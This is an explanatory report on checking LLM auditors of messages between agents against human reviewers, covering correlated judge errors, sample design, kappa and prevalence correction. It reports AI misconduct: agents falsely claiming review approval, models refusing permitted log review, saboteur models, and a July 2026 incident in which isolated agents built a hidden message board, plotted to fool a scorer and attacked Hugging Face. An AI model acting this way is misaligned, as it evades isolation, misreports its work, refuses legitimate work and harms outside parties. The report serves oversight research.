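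The software around the judge needs the same care. In an early version of that system, a faulty prompt caused the judge to return text without any scores, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell and the system chose the faulty prompt as the best. A message auditor with the same flaw could pass every message without auditing any. If a program can't read the verdict, it should record a failed check and rerun the check.

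### Why nine judges are worth about two

Using a panel instead of a single judge helps only when the panel's members make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though it didn't eliminate the bias.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels fall short of this. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. The number of effective votes is

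*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If φ is 0, every judge counts as a full vote. If φ is 1, the judges always fail together and the whole panel counts as one vote.

Suppose two auditors check the same 100 messages and each misjudges 20 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four messages. If they are both wrong on ten, the correlation between their errors, φ, is (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375. Three auditors with that correlation are worth 3 / 1.75, or about 1.7 independent votes, and nine are worth 9 / 4, or 2.25. Adding more auditors can never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.7.

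Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, the nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and the total can't exceed about 2.6 however many judges are added. The first five alone were worth 1.96. The table compares the panel with its best member and with a simulation in which each judge had the same error rate but erred independently. The table covers two similar reasoning tasks and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

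| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the task described above) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a designer needs labeled data to know which judge is best. More sophisticated ways of weighting the judges helped little, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction.

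Using judges from different vendors helped less than one might hope. Even the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different vendors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven gave 1.93 effective votes. Having the judges reason before they answered lowered the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, which is further evidence against expecting too much from written reasons.

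These sentence tasks are known to be ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for judgments about messages between agents, where it could be higher or lower.

A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Disagreement is more informative, since the panel was right on only 63% of the items its judges disagreed on. A designer who can afford several auditors might use two from different model families and look more closely when they disagree, instead of counting votes among nine.

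### Auditors that share the agents' blind spots

Correlated errors also occur between an auditor and the agents it checks, so Ren and colleagues recommend an auditor from a different model family. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

| Axis | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
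| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agents or their operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| Substrate: which components do auditor and agents share? | The same model family, prompts, tools and hosting | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence: who could have altered the records? | The agent's own account is the only record | Secure hardware or a similar mechanism vouches for how the records were made |

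The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a separate team in the travel company runs the Lisbon auditor (principal 1) on the agents' own model and tools (substrate 0), with logs that the agents can't edit (evidence 1), the overall grade is 0. A model and tools from another vendor could raise the substrate grade to 2, but the overall grade would rise only to 1, because the other two grades would still be 1. The rule assumes that a 1 on one axis is about as bad as a 1 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that they chose to write the scale this way.

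Their argument for a different substrate uses a simple probability model. Suppose that the agents and the auditor each overlook 10% of errors. If they do so independently, 1% of errors get past both. But suppose that some errors, a share γ of the total, fool everything built on the shared components. Then no number of auditors built on those components can reduce the share that escapes below γ. If γ is more than 1%, one fully independent auditor does better than any number of such auditors. (This γ has nothing to do with the judges' shifts above.)

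Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's panel to estimate an upper limit of 4.6% for γ, but the judges on that panel worked on a different task. The study's other numbers follow from assumed values, so they illustrate the argument rather than measure a real auditor. Full independence is also an ideal, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, including people.

A simple program that compares prices shares no model with the agents, so its errors come from other sources, but it can still share their data. If the researcher's tool saved only the first half of the hotel page and the cancellation terms were in the second half, the program, the auditor and the researcher would all miss them. Even perfect protection against tampering would not help, since nobody altered the record. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that each record show whether the reading was complete and what it left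 out. The auditor can then return "cannot tell" for the cancellation terms.

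## Comparing the auditor with human reviewers

A travel company can't learn from published results whether its own auditor is right about its agents' messages. It has to ask people to label some of those messages, then compare their labels with the auditor's flags. Several common ways of doing this make an auditor look better than it is.

### Designing the study

The company first needs written guidelines on what violates each principle. If the principle is "do not mislead other agents" and the researcher describes a noisy room as "lively", reviewers will probably disagree about that message unless the guidelines cover it. A short trial helps the reviewers find such cases. They label a few dozen messages, discuss the ones they disagree on, and add those to the guidelines as examples. They then start the real study with new messages.

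The designer also has to decide what the reviewers see. The study tests the auditor's judgment if they see exactly what it saw, and tests whether its verdicts are true if they also see the hotel page, which the auditor didn't see. A designer who confuses the two tests may rewrite the auditor's prompt when the real problem is missing evidence.

The sample needs enough violations to estimate the auditor's recall precisely. If an auditor catches 15 of the 20 violations in a random sample of 1,000 messages, its measured recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. If it catches 75 of 100, the interval narrows to between 65% and 83%, but at that rate of violations, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100.

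Finding rare kinds of violation requires even larger samples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained about 81% of the types on average, and reaching 99% took 2,000 runs. Misreading a tool's output, which may be what the researcher did with the hotel page, was among the rarest types.

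Reviewers can save time by labeling a fixed number of flagged messages and a fixed number of unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. The designer then has to weight each group's results by the group's real size. Another option is to plant violations, as Gosmar and Dahl did to test their Sentinel, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

At least two people should label each message, without seeing the auditor's verdict or each other's labels. With only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether the auditor or the reviewer is wrong when they disagree. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that one person checked 105 responses and acknowledges that this can't show whether human reviewers would agree with each other.

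Labels can also lose their independence after the first labeling. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the researchers labeled 138 coding answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every answer on which they and the judge disagreed. The final kappa was 0.91. But re-examining only the disagreements can raise agreement and never lower it, and it misses mistakes that the people and the judge share. It is safer to also report agreement with the original labels and to re-examine some of the answers on which the people and the judge agreed.

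For each principle, the designer uses the labels to measure how well the reviewers agree with each other, then how well the auditor agrees with them. A single average across principles could hide very poor judgments about privacy if the auditor judges prices very well.

The final flags need checking as well as the individual verdicts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validated only its final labels, because the combined result can be wrong even when most of the small decisions are right. In the five-item checklist for the researcher's note, for example, every verdict was right, but the 60% threshold left the note unflagged.

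Comparing the auditor's scores with human scores separately for each agent could also reveal self-preference. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checked whether its judge favored one family of models more than people did. The judge's ratings exceeded the human ones by 0.33 points for text written with GPT models and by 0.15 points for text written with Claude models, but the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

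### When reviewers disagree

Disagreement between human reviewers limits how good an auditor can appear. Suppose two reviewers agree on 80% of messages. On the other 20%, the auditor can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%, even if it is always right.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are violations, and a single reviewer finds all ten but also labels 2% of the acceptable messages as violations. That adds about 20 false labels. A perfect auditor would flag only the ten real violations, so its recall would appear to be 10 out of 30, or 33%. If a second reviewer independently made the same number of mistakes, the two would agree on fewer than one false label on average.

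The pattern of disagreements between reviewers can help show whether someone read carelessly or the principle is unclear. Careless mistakes are scattered, and the reviewer usually corrects them on a second look. When the principle is unclear, disagreements cluster on one kind of message, and both reviewers can defend their labels.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one label described what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. The judge's kappa with a human expert on this label was only 0.52, but two humans reached only 0.54 with each other. The label's categories appear to have been hard to tell apart, so a better judge model would not have fixed the low agreement.

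Clearer guidelines often help reviewers agree, but sometimes two verdicts are both reasonable. If two reviewers both think that "lively" could count as honest or misleading, they may appear to disagree only because each has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this forced choice with asking reviewers to select every reasonable answer. Another option is to add "maybe" and tell reviewers to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The designer can then count the auditor's verdict as an error only if the reviewers consider it unreasonable. "Maybe" should not also be used for "cannot tell", which means that evidence is missing.

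### Clinicians check a medical auditor

The study closest to message auditing is *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, by Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026). They tested six systems in which several agents discuss a medical question and settle on an answer. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, audited 14,400 cases, reading each discussion as it happened and checking for ten kinds of failure without interfering.

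To validate the auditor, Zhu and colleagues randomly chose 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had passed for each of ten kinds of failure, 400 steps in all. Three of six clinicians judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided. Fleiss' kappa was 0.631 among the clinicians, and Cohen's kappa was 0.730 between the auditor and the majority. The table shows five of the ten kinds of failure.

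| Failure | Clinicians' agreement with each other (kappa) | Auditor's agreement with the majority (kappa) | Flags the majority rejected | Failures among steps the auditor passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's role doesn't suit the task | 0.762 | 0.950 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Factual hallucination | 0.720 | 0.550 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| A "specialist" shows no specialist knowledge | 0.707 | 0.600 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
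| Deference to a role instead of evidence | 0.484 | 0.650 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictions ignored in the final decision | 0.414 | 0.800 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The auditor's rate of agreement with the clinicians' majority vote is higher than the clinicians' rate of agreement with each other, but the two rates aren't comparable because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with. If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time, independently, any two of them agree on about 75% of messages. An equally accurate auditor agrees with their majority vote on about 81%.

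The auditor did worst on factual hallucinations and missing specialist knowledge, where the clinicians agreed more than average, so those errors are probably the auditor's. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the auditor was weakest where the clinicians also found judgment hard. The auditor's high score on ignored contradictions is less reliable than it looks. The clinicians' kappa of 0.414 implies that they split two to one on roughly 40% of those steps, where one changed vote could have reversed the answer counted as correct.

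The headline recall is also misleading. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 96.5%, but half of their sample consisted of flagged steps, while in actual use the auditor flagged most kinds of failure much less often. In three of the six systems, it flagged about 10% of its checks for factual hallucination. At the error rates in the table, 1,000 such checks would give these results:

| | Real hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
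|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Auditor does not flag | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall would be 65 out of 155, or 42%, compared with 87% in the validation sample. The false-positive rate would be about 4%, compared with 28%. The sample therefore made the auditor look much better at catching hallucinations than it would be, but also much more likely to flag acceptable steps. The 42% is very uncertain because it depends on two missed cases out of 20. Chance variation in that count alone means recall could be anywhere from about 19% to 85%. A designer who wants to measure recall should therefore have reviewers spend most of their time on messages that the auditor passed.

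The clinicians could also see the correct answer to each medical question. That suits a study of whether a failure occurred, but a person watching live would not have the answers.

Agreement between human reviewers also depends on such details. In an earlier stage of the same project, two experts read whole discussions and marked which of the ten failures had occurred. Their kappa for the suppression of a correct minority view was 0.88, while the clinicians' kappa was 0.498 when they later judged single steps for the same failure. A company can't assume that its reviewers will agree as well as those in a published study, even if it copies the study's definitions.

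Agreement figures can also rest on very few examples, because the logs are so long. Six experts studied 200 conversation logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, to build an early list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.88, was measured on only 15 logs, which three of the experts labeled independently.

### Two assessors and 90 compliance scores

*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) compared a model with two people on a different task. The model scored three invented companies on 30 security and governance requirements each, from 0 (nothing in place) to 5, based on documents and written claims. A graduate student with auditing experience and an industry professional then scored the same 90 items without seeing the model's scores.

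The two human assessors gave the same score on 65 of the 90 items, or 72.2%. The model agreed with the average of their scores on 73 items, or 81.1%, which Bhaladhare describes as comparing favorably with the agreement between the assessors. But the assessors agreed only if their scores were identical, while the model agreed if its score was within half a point of their average. If the assessors gave 3 and 4, for example, the average was 3.5, and either score from the model counted as agreement.

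The assessors differed by one point on 23 items and by more on only two. A model that simply copied one assessor would therefore have agreed with the average on 88 of the 90 items, or 98%. By that standard, the real model's 81% looks rather weak. (The comparison favors the copy, because that assessor's own score is part of the average.)

Before they began, both assessors also saw the score range that Bhaladhare expected for each company, which may have made their scores more similar. A company that plants violations in a test should not tell its reviewers how many to expect.

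The disagreements are more useful than the overall agreement rate. For two items at one company, the only evidence was an undocumented written claim. Both assessors found the claims plausible and gave 3, while the model followed a strict rule about undocumented claims and gave 1. The same choice between accepting a plausible claim and requiring proof arises when an agent writes "I confirmed this with the hotel". If the company wants proof, the auditor is right to be stricter than the company's reviewers, and the guidelines should require the reviewers to ask for proof too.

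In another case, the instructions called for a diagram, but a company described its system in words. One assessor gave a 5 and the other gave a 3. They could disagree without either being careless because the instructions did not specify whether a complete description in another format was acceptable.

### Right by the rule, wrong about the run

An auditor can apply its criterion exactly as written and still misrepresent what an agent did. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result in 15% of calls. A simple program then labeled whether each agent had verified its work, counting any repeat of an earlier calculation as a check.

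In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead and reached the right answer, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. The program labeled the run as having no check, which was correct under its rule, but it would be wrong to infer from that label that the agent trusted the calculator.

The opposite mistake, giving too much credit, was more common in the human review. One of the researchers compared the program's label with the log in 81 runs and disagreed with the label in 14. In 12 of these, the program had given credit for a repeated calculation that was not a real check, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop. A planner that reloads the hotel page after a timeout could similarly get credit for verifying the cancellation terms.

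The program and the reviewer agreed on 82.7% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer found real verification in just six runs, so a program that never reported any would have agreed with the reviewer on 92.6%. The program reported verification in 16 runs, but the reviewer found it in only four of those.

Even these figures may make the program look more accurate than it is. The reviewer chose which runs to read, could see the automatic labels, and for most runs confirmed all the labels in a single step. After this review, Adeniji and colleagues revised another detector and tested it on the same runs. It agreed with the reviewer every time, a result they treat as an upper bound. A company that revises its auditor's prompt after reading the disagreements should test the new version on fresh messages.

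Two more people then labeled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any earlier labels. They agreed with each other perfectly on whether the final answer was right, but their kappa on whether the agent had verified its work was only 0.29. So the program's rule was poor, and the idea of "verification" was also unclear.

The same two people agreed more often on a narrower question. They were shown 60 calculator faults and asked which value the agent had used afterwards. Leaving out faults that either found impossible to judge, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases. They agreed in only 24 of 42 on whether the agent had quietly replaced the wrong value. Many of their disagreements arose because one person counted eight cases in which the agent repeated the calculation, although the definition excluded them. An example in the guidelines might have prevented that.

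For the Lisbon trip, "did the planner open the hotel page after it received the note?" is therefore a better criterion than "did the planner verify the note?", because reviewers are likely to agree on the answer. The answer doesn't show whether the planner read the cancellation terms, so the auditor's report should state only that the planner opened the page.

### Can the auditor take a reviewer's place?

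High agreement doesn't show whether a company could use the auditor instead of another human reviewer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this, which requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and compares both that person and the auditor with the people who remain. This avoids the unfair comparison with a majority. Suppose the reviewers are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the test leaves out Ana. For each message, it checks whether Ana's label or the auditor's matches more of the labels from Ben and Chloe. Two shares follow:

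- *ρ*<sub>auditor</sub> is the share of messages on which the auditor does at least as well as Ana.
- *ρ*<sub>Ana</sub> is the share on which Ana does at least as well as the auditor.

Ties count toward both. The auditor beats Ana if the data show, with statistical significance, that

*ρ*<sub>auditor</sub> > *ρ*<sub>Ana</sub> − ε

The margin ε gives the auditor some leeway because the auditor is cheaper than a person. The test repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe and corrects for running several tests at once. The auditor passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement when the stakes are high.

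For example, the auditor and Ana might tie on 80 of 100 messages, with the auditor closer to the others on 8 and Ana closer on 12. The auditor's share is then 0.88 and Ana's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.1, the auditor is close enough, but 100 messages are too few to rule out chance (*p* is about 0.09). With the same shares on 300 messages, *p* would fall to about 0.01.

In this basic form, the test can approve a useless auditor if violations are rare. Suppose all three reviewers label the same 2 messages out of 100 as violations, and the auditor never flags anything. The auditor ties with Ana on 98 messages and loses on 2, so its share is 0.98 and hers is 1. The difference is well within the margin, and the result is statistically significant. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. A company should use the modified version or make sure its sample has plenty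 of violations.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rules out studies like the medical one, where six clinicians shared the work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of messages with three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the auditor's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%, so if the human labels have an agreement of 0.60, the mixed labels need at least 0.56.

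The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so the auditor that never flags anything should fail. In the example with two violations, replacing one reviewer's labels with that auditor's would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model used whichever prompt worked best, the pass rate rose to 47%. Whether a model passed depended most on the task, so a pass on one principle is little reason to expect a pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for the model to match.

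A model can also be judged by how many people it would take to match it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured this for models that check grammar tests, which pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. The models had to find the pairs where native speakers rejected the official answer. These pairs were rare, making up 5.5% of one test. Models that had to choose the better sentence found only 9% to 20% of them, while a single person found 47%. By F1, no model or panel of models was equivalent to more than one person. This result is discouraging for an auditor, which also has to find rare violations.

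Passing any of these tests shows only that the auditor labels messages about as people do. If none of the reviewers opens the hotel page and they all accept the researcher's note, an auditor that reads the page and correctly flags the note will score lower than one that accepts it.

An auditor can also match the typical reviewer but miss problems that only a minority of reviewers notice. Suppose only reviewers from one country notice when a message makes a demeaning assumption about travelers from there. The auditor could miss every such message and still pass easily. Omar and colleagues recommend separate tests for each group of reviewers when the groups' perspectives matter, as they usually will for fairness and respect. That requires at least three reviewers from each group for every message. There seems to be no published study of this kind on messages between agents.

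## Keeping humans in the process after launch

Suppose the travel company's auditor matches its human reviewers well, and the company starts using it. Six months later, the agents may also book rental cars, so their messages contain insurance terms that no reviewer has labeled. The researcher may run on a new model that writes longer notes, and the company may have added a rule about passport numbers. The auditor may have changed too, even if nobody at the company modified it. In the citation tests by Kim and colleagues, one hosted model's false-positive rate doubled in four months.

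Ren and colleagues point out that rules for financial models assume a validated model gives the same output for the same inputs until the firm deliberately replaces it. Language-model agents break that assumption, and the US guidance that replaced the old standard in April 2026 does not cover them.

An upgrade can even stop an auditor from working. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to review logs of agents' behavior. Hall and Thompson had kept an older prompt so that they could compare results across studies, and they suspect that small changes to it would have solved the problem. A company that switches models without testing the new one might not notice the refusals for weeks.

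The company should repeat a small version of its validation study after every change it knows about. People also have to read messages continually to catch the changes it doesn't know about.

### What the reviewers should read

| Messages | What they measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the auditor | Precision, and the kinds of false alarm | Every violation that the auditor passed |
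| Random sample of unflagged messages | The share of unflagged messages that are violations | Rare kinds of violation, unless the sample is large |
| Planted messages with known labels | Recall and false-positive rate on familiar cases | Problems that nobody thought to plant |

Flagged messages are the easiest to review because someone has to deal with them anyway, but reviewing only those doesn't show how many violations the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 200 of 10,000 messages and reviewers confirm 50 as violations. Recall is 100% if the other 9,800 messages contain no violations, but only 9% if they contain 500. The reviewers would see the same 200 messages in both cases. They might also ask for a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, and would not notice if the auditor then missed more violations.

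MALT, a dataset from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), shows how much a search for misbehavior can miss. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR searched them using keywords, unusual scores and some help from models, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The other 8,229 seemed harmless and were labeled that way, but METR estimates from the reviewed transcripts that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong.

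Planted messages give a quick warning when the auditor changes, because the company already knows the right answers. They should go only to the auditor, since another agent could act on a planted note about free cancellation and make a real booking. The set also needs harmless messages so the company can measure false alarms. Copies of real messages with one detail changed are probably harder to spot than messages invented from scratch.

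A company with no labeled messages can still run a weaker check. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, a Norwegian tool for testing the safety of AI models, requires scores to clearly separate a model known to be safe from one known to be unsafe. It also requires scores to stabilize over repeated runs, and in its tests they settled to within about one point out of 100 after ten runs. The travel company could compare its normal researcher with one instructed to be careless. If the auditor gives both the same scores, something is wrong, but different scores don't show that its individual verdicts are right.

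### Estimating the true rate of violations

The share of messages that the auditor flags is a poor estimate of the share that are violations. If π is the true share, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the auditor flags

flagged rate = *r*π + *f*(1 − π) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)π

Solving for π gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the auditor flags 15% of messages and has the same recall (0.838) and false-positive rate (0.114) as Gemma in the Sentinel test. The true violation rate is then (0.15 − 0.114) / (0.838 − 0.114) = 0.036 / 0.724, or about 5%. Out of 1,000 messages, about 50 are violations. The auditor flags 150 messages, of which about 42 are violations and 108 are false alarms.

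The formula can also show that the error rates from the test no longer apply. If the same auditor flagged only 10% of messages, the estimated rate would be about −2%, which is impossible. Unless chance explains the gap, the false-positive rate on this traffic must be lower than in the test.

Recall and the false-positive rate are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the result. If the auditor has scored *n* messages, and people have labeled *m*<sub>0</sub> acceptable messages and *m*<sub>1</sub> violations to measure its errors, the standard error of the true rate is approximately

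√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + π² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> ] / (*r* − *f*)

where *p* is the flagged rate. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, with small adjustments.

With 10,000 scored messages and the Sentinel test's 500 labels of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 0.8% to 8.5%, so the estimate of 5% is much less precise than it looks. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. If the company had labels for 2,000 acceptable messages instead of 500, the interval would narrow to about 2.8% to 7.0%. Labeling more violations or scoring more traffic would barely change the interval.

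Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten labeled violations and ten labeled acceptable messages, to find out which kind needs more labels. When violations are rare, acceptable messages will usually need more, and they are also easier to find.

The interval doesn't account for changes in the auditor's error rates since people measured them. If the false-positive rate had risen from 11.4% to 13%, the same 15% flagged rate would mean only 2.8% of messages were violations. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when violations become more or less common, as long as recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

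Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail when a different model writes the text. Two judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. The table shows Youden's *J*, which equals *r* − *f*, the denominator of the correction. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Judge and subject | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
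|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, math | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, math | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers. One comparison that used the same error rates for both confidently favored the less accurate model. In one of Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in *J* made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

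The travel company therefore can't use old error rates to tell whether a new researcher model breaks the rules less often than the old one. It needs fresh labels for the new model's messages, even if the auditor is the same. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on any corrected comparison.

### What 300 clean messages show

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages is a more direct way to look for missed violations. Suppose reviewers read 300 and find none. If a share *x* of all unflagged messages were violations, the chance of that result would be (1 − *x*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *x* is 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of unflagged messages are violations. If reviewers found one violation in the sample, that limit would rise to about 1.6%.

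A 1% limit on the violation rate among unflagged messages can allow many missed violations, because that group is very large. In the example with 200 flags and 50 confirmed violations, up to 97 of the 9,800 unflagged messages could be violations. If 97 were, the auditor would have caught only 50 of 147 violations, a recall of 34%.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%. To judge the researcher's note about the Aurora, for example, they would have to open the hotel page.

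The sample can also test the corrected estimate. With Gemma's error rates and 15% of messages flagged, just under 1% of the unflagged messages should be violations, or about three in a sample of 300. If the reviewers found ten, the auditor's recall would probably be lower than the company thought. A team that reads 60 unflagged messages a week would reach 300 in five weeks, though combining the weeks assumes that nothing important changed over that time.

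### Which cases go to a person

Reviewing random samples shows how accurate the auditor is, but a person also needs to decide what to do about some individual messages. Candidates are messages involving payments or other actions that are hard to undo, messages the auditor marks "cannot tell", and messages on which two auditors disagree. If the company had a trustworthy measure of the auditor's confidence, it could also escalate messages when the auditor is unsure.

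*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a judge's confidence threshold, λ, to meet a target level of agreement with people. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least λ, and otherwise passes the case on. The researchers start with a very strict λ and compare the judge's confident verdicts with human labels. They calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and lower λ as long as that limit stays within what the target allows.

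Suppose the company wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% chance that its choice of λ misses this target. If the auditor disagrees with people on 20 of 300 confident verdicts, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so this λ is acceptable. If it disagrees on 25, the observed rate is only 8.3%, but the upper limit is almost 11%, so the company has to keep λ higher.

The judge's stated confidence is unreliable. Jung and colleagues found that even GPT-4 overestimated how often people would agree with it. They instead show the model a few verdicts by one person and ask it to predict that person's next verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people. Confidence is the average probability of the leading verdict across these runs, so it falls when the simulated people disagree.

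A test of the method on pairs of summaries used 500 human-labeled pairs to set the thresholds. The target was 90% agreement with human judgments. Cases that a small model was unsure about went to a larger one, and those that the larger one was also unsure about went to GPT-4. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 alone never met the target when it had to judge every case. When it judged only cases where it gave its verdict a probability of at least 90%, it met the target in 42% of splits.

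The remaining 44.3% of cases would be 4,430 out of every 10,000 messages, far too many for most companies to read. Most messages between agents are probably easier to judge than a choice between two summaries, but Jung and colleagues did not test such messages. They found that their system tended to abstain on cases that people considered subjective, so an escalated message may need two reviewers.

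Overall agreement is also the wrong target when violations are rare, because an auditor that confidently passed everything would meet it. The company should set separate targets for flags and for passes. It also has to set λ again when the messages change, because the guarantee covers only cases like those in the labeled sample.

### Reviewers who stop checking

A human reviewer helps only if they check the auditor's decisions. Reviewers may start to approve whatever the auditor decides if it is usually right, or to dismiss its flags if most are false alarms. At a precision of 7%, a reviewer who rejected every flag without reading it would be right 93% of the time.

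One way to keep reviewers from deferring to the auditor is to hide its verdict until they have labeled the message. The company can also add planted messages to the review queue, some with deliberately wrong verdicts. If reviewers accept those verdicts, they are deferring to the auditor. The queue should be short enough for reviewers to read the messages themselves and not just the auditor's summaries.

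People who read transcripts themselves can catch sabotage that an automated auditor misses. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models, an automated auditing agent exposed only one on its own. Guided by the automated scores, a person then read some of the transcripts rated highest for concerning behavior and found the evidence needed to catch the other two.

The company should also record what its reviewers do. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence that a later review needs, including who approved, overrode or escalated a decision, and why. In the studies of trading agents they surveyed, this kind was only the eighth most commonly recorded. The record has to come from the review system, because agents can misreport approvals. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found agents that falsely claimed approval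 from a review agent.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be for people to check AI readers when there is too much to read. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, built a message board. They wrote their messages in the names of folders they created in a shared software cache.

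The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the test's automated scorer. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to learn how the scorer worked.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model calls cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided the credits for free.

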